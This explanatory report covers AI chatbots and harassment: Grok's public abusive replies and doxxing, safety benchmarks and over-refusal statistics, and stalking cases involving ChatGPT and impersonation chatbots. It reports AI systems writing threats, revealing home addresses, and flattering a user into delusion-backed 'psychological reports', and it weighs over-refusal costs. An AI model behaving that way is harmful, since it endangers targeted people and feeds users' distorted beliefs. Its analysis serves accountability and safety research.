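A harasser who uses an ordinary chatbot has to send or post the text himself. On X, as Kirschenbaum (2026) explains in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, any post that tags @grok serves as a prompt, and the answer appears as a public reply that others can like and repost. The user can therefore get a message written and published with a single request. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of such requests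 over the following months.

The public setting also lets the target watch the abuse arrive. Stancil scrolled through his notifications for a local television station and described them as "threats, threats, threats". Bystanders could see what the bot would write and then ask it for something worse. Stancil told the Star Tribune that it had "a mob atmosphere". Taking part was probably also easier because users didn't have to write a rape threat themselves and could just type a question starting with "hypothetically".

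Hundreds of people made the requests, but the abuse came from one account, which belonged to the company. In MPR News' *Social media AI bot targets Minneapolis attorney and liberal political commentator* (2025), Stancil says he knew what online attacks were like, but that it was different when they came from "the official product of the website", in a volume he couldn't keep up with. Platforms normally act against the accounts that post abuse, and here X had to act against its own. The company could stop the bot's part in the pile-on at once by switching off Grok's text replies, an option it doesn't have when hundreds of people write the insults themselves.

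Saeedy's statement that Grok was giving the advice to millions of people on X describes the potential audience. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. Their sample starts five weeks after the incident, so it excludes the posts about Stancil, which became national news and surely drew more views. A break-in plan can be dangerous even if only one person reads it. Stancil said the bot disturbed him less than the people asking the questions. Less than four weeks before the posts, a gunman had killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator, and her husband in their home.

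Grok was much less abusive on ordinary days. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Automated screening flagged 366 of its replies as toxic, or 0.09%, and none as a threat. The study sampled July less heavily and could not include posts that X had already deleted, so it provides little evidence about 8 July itself. Most of the toxic replies came when users told Grok to play a character, or when they swore at it and it swore back. Swearing back resembles the tone-matching that xAI blamed for the July posts.

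### Who harassed him

The users who asked for the posts harassed Stancil in the ordinary sense of the word. They chose him and asked for material likely to frighten him, where he could see it. Many may have sent only one request, as often happens in a pile-on. Some could claim they were only testing the bot, which was probably true of a few.

There is no sign that xAI wanted Grok to attack Stancil, which makes it harder to call the company a harasser. But xAI wrote Grok's instructions, ran the account and published the results. Stancil compared xAI to a company that takes the seat belts off a roller coaster, making it "completely predictable" that someone will fall out. In an interview quoted in Mediaite's *Local News Interviews Will Stancil About Elon Musk's Grok*, he called the change a "policy decision" by Musk.

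Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to be manipulated", which puts part of the blame on the users. They deserve it, but Stancil said the bot had previously refused similar requests, and xAI's ablations also trace the change in behaviour to Grok's instructions. The fairest conclusion is probably that the users harassed Stancil and that xAI carelessly supplied both the model that wrote the posts and the account that published them.

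Butler (2025), in *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, argues that suing the company is better than pursuing each user, because guardrails prevent the harm at its source. Butler relies on Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which she brought after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claim proceed and declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. That was an early ruling, and Garcia's son used the product himself, whereas Stancil was the subject of other people's requests.

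In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily thought broad limits on hateful but lawful AI speech would violate the US constitution. He saw more promise in defamation claims. But defamation would fit Stancil's case poorly, because a rape fantasy is hardly a factual claim about him.

On the day of the posts, Stancil invited lawyers to sue X and use discovery, the process that forces a company to hand over internal documents, to learn why Grok had changed. By 11 July he had told MPR News that he was in the "beginning phases" of legal action. The AI Incident Database still describes him as having begun to pursue it, but news coverage does not appear to record a filed suit, so it is unclear whether he went further.

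Others have since gone to court over who is to blame. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI for harassment over sexualised images of her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). xAI later sued a user, arguing that he had manipulated the chatbot, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

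### The case for a less restrictive assistant

Musk defends a blunter chatbot by pointing to the training data. In a post of 13 July 2025, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that the internet contains a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller right-wing one and little in between. On this view, a model that learns from such text will inherit its slant unless the developer counteracts it, and telling the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims is a way to do so. xAI describes its aim as "truth-seeking". Musk and President Trump have also called attempts to regulate X an attack on free speech, according to PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* (2026).

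The way people use Grok gives this argument some support. Mei and colleagues classed about 22% of interactions as fact-checking, often in the middle of a dispute, and found that the bot frequently stood by its answers when users objected. Common topics in Migliarini and colleagues' data include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. A bot that avoided offending anyone would be little use in those conversations. In one of them, Grok wrote that X's blocking of opposition accounts in Turkey served President Erdoğan's censorship goals, a fairly sharp criticism of its owner's company.

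But a plan to break into someone's home is not an unpopular truth, and xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" rather than defend it as one. It is harder to know whether a developer can make a model blunter about politics without weakening its refusals. Himanshu Tyagi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science, told CNN that developers don't understand well how unlocking one behaviour affects others. Riedl added that putting a few more words in a system prompt sometimes does almost nothing and sometimes has a huge effect. Developers could reduce this risk without giving up bluntness by testing each new prompt on requests for violence against named people before releasing it.

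### Grok and private individuals since July 2025

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, still maintained a public page of prompts for the @grok bot in August 2026. Its terms of service prohibit violating a person's privacy, but in late 2025 Grok was doing so itself. Straight Arrow News' *Want to know where Barstool founder Dave Portnoy lives?* reports that the bot revealed the home address of Portnoy, a media celebrity, on X, and raises the question of how the platform's ban on doxxing applies to an automated account.

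*Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reports a test in which Harrison Dupré and a colleague gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often with just the word "address". Grok immediately returned correct current home addresses for ten of them and outdated ones for another seven. It refused outright only once, and it often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names without being asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests. *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker's best friend* (Cluley, 2025) describes a further finding that Grok gave detailed guidance on stalking and surveillance.

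Much of this information was already available from companies that collect and sell personal records, usually without breaking federal privacy law. Their databases are often crowded and confusing, but Grok could search them and compare the results with social media profiles and workplace websites in one step. It also returned addresses for the wrong people in about a dozen cases, which could lead a stalker to a stranger's home. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on the 2026 versions of Grok, so it is unclear whether xAI has fixed the problem.

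## Testing whether models refuse harassment and allow criticism

Harrison Dupré's test of Grok with 33 names was a small version of the tests developers run before releasing a model. A tester sends the model requests it should decline, judges the replies and reports the share that were acceptable. That share means little on its own, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Careful testers also send legitimate requests that look similar and report the share the model refuses, which is called the over-refusal rate.

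### How a refusal test works

Anthropic (2026) describes a simple test of this kind on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety results. The company assembled 600 requests about elections, based on patterns in real use. Claude should decline 300 of them, such as requests for false information about how to vote, and answer the other 300. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones.

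A harassment test could use pairs of requests that differ in one detail. One might ask for an angry letter to a landlord about a deposit, and the other for the same letter with a mention of his daughter's school. A model passes if it writes the first letter and refuses the second because of the implied threat. If it refuses both, it is probably refusing because of the angry tone.

Another language model often grades the replies. OpenAI uses grading models that check whether a reply breaks the company's policies. A reply can pass by refusing outright or by leaving out the harmful part and helping with the rest, so the published scores are not strictly refusal rates.

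Judges also make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, reports a lower score on hateful content than the previous model's. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The test had counted these translations as failures, though victims need the same kind of help to read abusive messages in a foreign language.

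### OpenAI's harassment scores

In the same report, from April 2026, OpenAI scored harassment separately. GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable reply in 82.2% of cases, its lowest result in nine categories. It fails far less often in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around difficult conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well. In 2025, OpenAI reported 67.2% for its o3 model and 80.3% for ChatGPT agent in a similar category.

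Harassment is probably harder to recognise than hate speech because it has fewer telltale words, such as slurs. A cruel remark about someone's divorce may contain no unusual words. Padhi and colleagues found a similar pattern with their Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, first released in October 2025. In two models that are now outdated, safeguards worked less well against plain insults than against sexual or racial abuse.

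Three months after the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merged harassment and hate into one category to remove overlaps, and the scores then looked much better.

| Model | Harassment (April 2026) | Hate (April 2026) | Merged category (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.6% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 86.8% | 100% |
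| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | Not tested | 98.2% |

For the three oldest models, the merged score equals the earlier score for hate alone, so it seems to leave out their weaker results on harassment. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, which makes scores from different reports hard to compare. The near-perfect result for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence that it handles harassment better than GPT-5.5 did.

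The merged test may also be small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, gives scores of 98.2% for Sol and 96.5% for Luna, a smaller model. One failure for Sol and two for Luna in a set of about 57 conversations would produce those scores.

OpenAI also estimates how often its models break the harassment policy in everyday use. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply and labels the results automatically. In April it estimated that 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies might violate the policy. In July the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000. Most of that apparent drop probably comes from changes in the method, since OpenAI says the two estimates are not comparable and found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the new method. The estimates don't account for filters and other safeguards, so fewer violations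 should reach users.

### Anthropic's combined scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes tests with harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. The tests cover 16 policy areas, but the main results for single messages are totals across all areas, so they don't show how the model performs on harassment.

Without a system prompt, the model avoided helping with 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the legitimate ones. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt, it avoided helping with 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the legitimate ones. The system prompt thus eliminated about nine-tenths of the harmful replies but caused a few wrong refusals. System prompts can also weaken refusals, as a few lines about tone did with Grok in July 2025.

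Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored lower than other recent Claude models. Anthropic traced most of the gap between it and the previous release to questions about illegal drugs, and a smaller part to questions about targeted violence. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failed replies discouraged drug use but included practical details.

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user with a particular personality, aim and set of tactics. The tested model passes a conversation only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, the new model did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on tracking and surveillance. This matters for harassment because a stalker may want help finding someone more than help writing to her.

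### Whether models follow their published rules

These scores measure how well a model avoids forbidden content, but developers' rules also cover tone, honesty and when to help. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow all of their developers' published guidelines. They used a language model to write test prompts for each rule, kept 20 per rule and had other models judge the replies.

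When each developer's own model judged its replies, Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The models are now old; the newest in the study were from the generation of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ranking is also hard to interpret because each company's models were tested against a different set of rules. Google's set had 23 rules, written in 2022 for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow, while OpenAI's had 46 and Anthropic's 49.

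The study's more useful finding is that judges can apply a rule's wording and miss its purpose. One OpenAI rule required the model to help prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. A judge could make the same mistake with OpenAI's rule against abuse, for example by failing a model for writing a roast the user requested.

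### Tests of agents

Agents need separate tests because they can send a message before anyone has read it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has ten basic tasks for each of 11 kinds of harm, including harassment. Versions with fewer details or with a hint about the first step bring the number of harassment tasks to 40. Each task requires two to eight tools, such as a search engine and an email program. The tools are simulated, so no messages reach anyone.

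Most of the scoring used fixed checks, such as whether the agent had written to the right address. A language model judged only narrow questions, such as whether an email was convincing. Another judge checked all of the agent's messages for refusals, because some agents refused only after using several tools. In a harassment campaign, a refusal that late may come after the first abusive message has been sent.

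The researchers also wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful task. For example, one harmful task was to find a forger and order a fake passport by email, and its counterpart was to email a consulate about a lost passport. They found that leading models of the time often complied with openly malicious requests, which suggested that safety training for chatbots did not fully carry over to agents.

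Newer agents still carry out some harmful tasks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic reported results for 112 tasks in which Claude controlled a computer. The tasks included gathering personal data without consent, posting harmful material and carrying out large-scale abuse. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of them, compared with 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. The larger Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted customers, refused the most, at 87.5%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its products.

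### Filters and bad language

A developer can also use a filter to catch what the model fails to refuse, but filters can block acceptable text too. For *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups. Three researchers labelled the results, which left 7,838 texts, slightly under half of them hateful. The team tested eight hate-speech detectors on these texts and gave each an F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

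The best detector scored 0.864 overall. Google's Perspective scored 0.878 on texts by GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on texts by the newer GPT-4, and OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.658 on GPT-4's texts. This was partly because GPT-4 used more profanity, even in harmless texts, 53% of which contained it, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective wrongly flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's harmless texts.

Both models are long out of date, and the texts concern groups, not named people. But the results suggest that a filter can perform worse when the model it checks changes style. A filter that treats swearing as a sign of hate would also flag a woman who swears while telling her friend that the man harassing her is a coward.

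### Satire and criticism of real people

The tests above reveal little about whether a model will help someone mock a real mayor. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out real names for ethical reasons, and Shen and colleagues asked for statements about groups. Anthropic's over-refusal rate of 0.34% covers harmless requests on sensitive subjects in all 16 policy areas. A model could refuse every request for a joke about a politician and still do well overall if the test included only a few such requests.

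OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress on over-refusal in general. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate requests on sensitive or easily misread topics. It was also less likely to add judgmental warnings. This matters for satire because a model that writes a poem and then adds a lecture on kindness has only partly succeeded, but would be scored as fully successful if only refusals were counted.

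Anthropic's test of political even-handedness is more relevant here. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of healthcare. A model compares the quality of the two answers and checks for refusals. Without a system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9%, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5, and refused less often. But in a separate set of simulated sessions, Sonnet 5.5 dodged sensitive political and social questions slightly more often than most recent Claude models.

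A similar test could ask for the same satirical poem about a Democratic senator and a Republican one, and compare the results. It would also need requests about private individuals, such as a true but damaging review of a local builder, or a police statement in which a victim quotes the threats she received. A model should help with all of these, but an overcautious one might refuse because they name someone or contain hostile language.

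### Why a low error rate can still mean many wrong refusals

Even a small over-refusal rate can affect many people, because most users aren't trying to harass anyone. As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, and 1,000 of them are meant to harass someone. If the model refuses 95% of those and 2% of the rest, it correctly refuses 950 requests and wrongly refuses 19,980.

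The model refuses 950 of the 1,000 harassing requests and helps with the other 50. It also refuses 2% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, which is 19,980. It therefore makes about 21 wrong refusals for every correct one, even though it handles at least 95% of each group correctly. To make no more wrong refusals than correct ones, it could refuse only about one legitimate request in 1,050.

A stricter or narrower rule changes both numbers. The rates in the next table are also invented.

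| Rule | Harassing requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Wrong refusals for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: refuses 95% of harassment and 2% of the rest | 950 | 19,980 | 21 |
| Stricter: 99% and 3% | 990 | 29,970 | 30 |
| Narrower: 80% and 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 1.2 |

The stricter rule stops 40 more harassing requests but also refuses another 9,990 legitimate ones, or about 250 for each additional harassing request it stops. The narrower rule lets through 150 more harassing requests than the original but avoids refusing almost 19,000 other users.

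The choice depends on how bad each mistake is. A developer might reasonably accept irritating 250 users to stop one request for a credible death threat. Few legitimate requests look like requests for a death threat, so a strict rule would probably cause far fewer wrongful refusals than in the example. A strict rule is much harder to justify for insults, because they usually do less damage, many people have good reasons to write something rude, and someone who is refused an insult can easily think of one.

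Wrong refusals would also affect some users much more than others, because a model is unlikely to refuse a request for, say, a soup recipe. If 50,000 of the million requests were complaints, satire or accounts of abuse, and all 19,980 mistakes were among them, the model would wrongly refuse about two in five of those requests, including some from victims of harassment asking for help.

Real over-refusal rates can be much lower than 2%. At the 0.34% that Anthropic measured on claude.ai, the example would produce about 3,400 wrong refusals, still more than three for each correct one. The true number would probably be even lower, because Anthropic's test consists of sensitive requests and most ordinary ones are easier. A real figure for the share of requests that are harassing is harder to find. OpenAI's estimate of 8.6 violations in 100,000 replies counts only the model's failures, so it omits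 harassing requests that the model handled properly.

A developer can avoid some of these trade-offs by looking for responses between full help and refusal. A model could write the tenant's angry letter but leave out any mention of the landlord's daughter. It could also help with borderline requests and leave repeated abuse to account monitoring, which can draw on more evidence. This would avoid refusing people who are angry once, but a harasser would still get help with his first few letters.

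### Campaigns in pieces and facts the model can't check

A test that presents one request at a time can't detect a campaign spread over several chats, like the tenant's forty fake reviews, so a model could get a perfect score and still help with one.

Tests with longer conversations cover part of this gap. In 2026, Anthropic introduced 16 scenarios about covert influence campaigns, with ten conversations for each. The simulated users reveal their purpose gradually, and some of their requests look like ordinary office work, such as editing text or sorting posts. The scenarios include profiling dissidents and activists. Helping towards a harmful result counts as a failure, even if the model stops partway.

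In these tests, Fable 5.1 helped with normal messages for a social media campaign but declined to produce a posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Anthropic's reviewers also found that, in longer conversations in general, the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A test that ends after the first refusal would not show whether the model later relaxes that limit.

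OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which typically no single message reveals a harmful purpose, but only for self-harm and violence. It also ran these tests with a safeguard that gathers warning signs from several conversations, which is closer to how a court considers a course of conduct. A harassment version of the tests would have to include people who have good reason to complain about the same person many times, such as a mother whose former husband keeps missing child support payments.

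Even in longer conversations, the model can't check some facts, such as whether the tenant wrecked the kitchen. If an honest tenant and a dishonest one send the same request for a review, the model can't reliably treat them differently, and neither can a judge who sees only the conversation. Testers can write the missing facts into the request or leave such cases out, but then the score covers only disputes that a reader can settle from the text. Web search could help with a senator, whose votes and speeches are on record, but the model will usually find little about a private landlord's quarrel with a tenant.

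## Stalkers who used chatbots: Jane Doe's lawsuit and two prosecutions

A one-sided complaint about a former girlfriend may be part of a stalking campaign. Chatbots have featured in three stalking cases that reached American courts. A San Francisco woman identified as Jane Doe alleges in a civil lawsuit against OpenAI that her former partner had ChatGPT write psychological reports about her. James Florence, from Massachusetts, set up chatbots that impersonated a woman he was stalking. Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, said that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Florence and Dadig pleaded guilty to federal crimes, while Doe's claims remain allegations.

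### Doe's account

Doe sued OpenAI in a California state court on 9 April 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC, describes her former partner as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur but does not name him. Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* (2026) reports that he first used ChatGPT to talk through their break-up in 2024. After months of heavy use, he was convinced that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. The model he was using, GPT-4o, allegedly agreed with him and treated helicopters near his home as evidence of surveillance.

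In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied by email that he had never met anyone qualified to assess him, and that ChatGPT scored him as "a level 10 in sanity".

Doe alleges that he also had ChatGPT produce dozens of reports on her character and mental health and sent such material to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One report gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. She says he also spoofed her work email address, contacted her former employers and disclosed private medical information.

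Doe knows about his dealings with OpenAI because he kept blind-copying her on the emails. The table lists the events in the order she describes.

| Date | What allegedly happened | Doe's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI closes his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal the same day | OpenAI's emails to him |
| 29 August | OpenAI tells him the closure was a mistake, apologises and restores his access | OpenAI's email to him |
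| By 31 August | He asks for his paid plan back and includes a link to a report on Doe; staff reply with advice on logging in | His emails and OpenAI's reply |
| 13 November | Doe tells OpenAI that he is stalking her with ChatGPT's help and asks for a permanent ban | Her email |
| 14 November | OpenAI calls her report "extremely serious and troubling"; she hears nothing more | OpenAI's reply |
| 30 December to 6 January 2026 | He leaves threatening voicemails, sends her family an encoded message and texts her to ask who is going to kill her | The messages |
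| January | Police arrest him, and he faces four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon; a court later finds him unfit to stand trial | Criminal case |
| 8 April | The court orders his release because the state took too long to move him to a mental health facility | Criminal case |

Doe has not seen his chat logs. Her lawyers worked from the reports he sent her, his emails and his own descriptions of his conversations. These can show what the model wrote, but not what he asked for, how many versions he rejected or how often its replies contradicted him.

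### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI has not publicly explained why it restored the account. Doe's lawyers argue that the reviewer ignored obvious danger, because the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knows those titles from a screenshot the user sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the restoration, so the screenshot doesn't prove that the conversations existed when the reviewer checked the account.

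The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that it may refer to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their babies. He had written a great deal about this, including a file on "400 million" such cases every night. An automated check for weapons could have flagged that material by mistake. If so, the reviewer was right to cancel the weapons flag but still missed the harassment of Doe.

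By the end of August, OpenAI's staff had a clearer warning. The man had sent them a link to a report that gave Doe's full name. He described the report as scientific research inspired by the worst "relational abuse" he had ever suffered. A support worker dealing with a login problem could easily have skipped the link.

OpenAI's handling of Doe's own email in November is much harder to excuse. She identified the account, called its owner her stalker, described the reports and said who had received them. OpenAI now had her side of the story and could compare it with the conversations on its servers. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. Doe can say only that nobody contacted her again and that the user kept his access.

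Her lawsuit relies partly on negligent entrustment, a claim better known from cases where someone lends a car to a driver they know is dangerous. She also argues that GPT-4o was a defective product. The entrustment claim depends heavily on what OpenAI knew, so the November email may matter more to it than anything the model wrote.

In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), an urgent request for a court order, Doe asked the judge to bar the man from all OpenAI products and to make the company check that he had not opened new accounts. OpenAI said it had suspended the accounts it had identified and was reviewing her filing. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

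OpenAI argued at the hearing that barring someone from all use of ChatGPT could violate the First Amendment. It cited a Supreme Court decision against a broad ban on using internet platforms. The Volokh Conspiracy raises the same concern, partly because the man was not in court to defend himself. It sees no constitutional problem if OpenAI itself chooses to close an account.

News coverage does not appear to record what happened at the May hearing. As of late 2026, there is no reported ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

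### How a grievance becomes a psychological report

In the passages that Doe's lawyers quote, GPT-4o treated her former partner's version of the relationship as fact, whereas a friend who knew them both might have asked for her side.

The model then allegedly put his complaints into clinical language, describing Doe's attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern" and other things she had done as "projection" and "gaslighting". These words can describe real abuse, but they also make an accusation hard to answer, since a denial can be treated as further gaslighting.

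A report subtitled "Strict Mode Edition" then rated Doe on twelve "behavioral dimensions" and gave her a final score of 26%. In her email to OpenAI, she mentions a score of 31.2 out of 120, which is the same percentage and suggests ten points per dimension. The decimal point makes the score look like a measurement, but Doe had never spoken to the model, and her accuser had supplied all the evidence.

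Other details made the reports seem more expert. The model allegedly presented them as the work of an "Analytical AI Framework" operating at a level worth $3,000 an hour. At least one report included a statement that it followed a citation style related to that of the American Psychological Association, but no such style exists.

The result hides where the accusations came from. If a former boyfriend sends Doe's manager six furious pages, the manager will probably attribute them to his anger. A report in the third person, with headings and scores, looks as though someone else has examined the matter. The woman whose fiancé sent her ChatGPT screenshots told Harrison Dupré that he would ask why the chatbot said such things about her if they weren't true. He treated it as an independent source, although its answers were based on what he had told it.

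The reports may also have convinced the man who requested them. In his July email, he recalled that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" and said it had changed its assessment after thousands of hours of consistent input. He took this as proof that he was right, but more likely his persistence, together with a memory feature that carried details between conversations, pulled the answers towards what he already believed.

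Chatbots tend to agree with their users partly because developers train them to give the kinds of replies that people rate highly, and people often prefer agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and in August the company acknowledged that the model's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and newer models may handle such a user better.

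Research on other users points to the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a study of 19 real conversations in which chatbots amplified users' distorted beliefs. Some of those users later acted dangerously. A Stanford summary (2026) attributes these spirals to chatbots that offer comfort and validation without criticism. The study can show how this happens, but 19 conversations are too few to establish how common it is.

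### Why a rule about abusive wording misses a false diagnosis

A report that scores someone for "Relational Communication Fidelity" can be written without slurs, swearing or threats. OpenAI's default against abuse offers little protection here because a user can turn it off. A filter that looks for insults would be more likely to flag the man's messages to Doe, in which he swore at her, than the reports. GPT-4o allegedly told him that the swearing was a "calculated" move to protect them both from further distress.

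The calm tone can make the damage worse, because a client who might delete a rant may read an apparently professional assessment and wonder whether Doe is safe to work with.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibited defamation and the evaluation or classification of people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including "social scoring". These two rules covered the reports better than the rule on abuse did. The rule on scoring was probably written with governments and companies in mind, but an integrity score of 26% fits it well. To enforce either rule, staff or monitoring software first had to notice what the man was doing.

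A developer could give the model a similar rule, such as declining to diagnose or score a named private individual based on the account of someone in conflict with them. The model's response would then depend on the kind of document the user requested, regardless of how politely he asked.

### James Florence's impersonation chatbots

Florence, an IT professional, stalked more than a dozen women over 16 years. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. That July a federal judge in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced* (2025). The sentence covers far more than his use of chatbots, since he also hacked accounts, stole underwear and posted thousands of fake sexual images.

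Florence admitted the facts about the chatbots in the Justice Department's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), so they are better established than the facts in Doe's case. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he used one woman's name, image and personal details to create at least three chatbots on two platforms. If a stranger asked one of the chatbots where the woman lived, it could give her real home address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

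GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots* identifies the woman as a university professor and names CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI among the services the man used. Both let people design a character and decide how it responds, including in sexual conversations. The creator writes the character's instructions once, and other users then talk to it.

Florence had been impersonating her for years without AI. In late 2017 he posted an advertisement that seemed to come from her among requests for casual sex on Craigslist, a classified ads site. If men replied to an advertisement, he had to write back himself to keep up the pretence, whereas a chatbot could answer any number of them in her name without his involvement.

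It is unclear how much harm the chatbots added. Florence used at least 30 accounts on at least 15 websites to harass this woman, and strangers sent her dozens of distressing messages. The agreed facts connect those messages to her images and information online in general, so we can't tell from them how many of the senders had talked to a chatbot. The harassment continued after Florence's arrest, and many of his victims were still hearing from strangers when the court sentenced him.

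The model behind such a chatbot has little chance of detecting a stalker from the conversation, because the stalker isn't taking part. The person chatting may believe the character is invented, and the character's replies may be friendly. The platform is better placed to act when someone creates the character. A fictional companion rarely needs a real street address or phone number, and software can search for both. Names are harder to check because an invented character may share one with thousands of real people.

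### Brett Dadig and ChatGPT's encouragement

Dadig, 31, considered himself an influencer and talked on his podcast about wanting a wife. Federal prosecutors indicted him on 14 counts in December 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025). They said he had stalked 11 women, many of whom worked at gyms. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, published their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. When businesses in one city banned him and reported him to the police, he moved on to another.

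He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026. In October Judge Marilyn Horan sentenced him to 46 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer sentenced to nearly 4 years in prison*. The prison term was in the middle of the federal guideline range, which TribLive had reported as 41 to 51 months. The judge called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", as quoted in WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

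According to the indictment, quoted in Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". He said it had told him to continue the podcast because "haters" meant money, and that the attention proved he was relevant. It also supposedly advised him to keep messaging women and to visit places where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities.

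Most of this account comes from Dadig himself. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* attributes to him the claim that the chatbot encouraged him, and he had an audience to impress. But Harrison Dupré notes that screenshots reported by *Rolling Stone* also show the chatbot affirming his beliefs. The Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) repeats that he relied on a chatbot's advice while stalking his victims. None of this establishes that he would have left the women alone without the chatbot. His lawyer told the court that he had been severely ill with bipolar disorder, and Florida hospitals had admitted him three times that autumn.

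Much of the reported advice would be harmless for someone else but was terrible for Dadig, whom several gyms had banned for harassing women. A lonely man who asks how to meet a partner may benefit from joining a gym, and a struggling podcaster may need to hear that critics are part of the job. It isn't publicly known whether Dadig told ChatGPT about the bans. If he did, the model had enough information to suggest that he stop approaching women at gyms. A rule against writing abusive messages wouldn't have helped, because the reported conversations were mostly about his own life.

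### Other cases in Futurism's reporting

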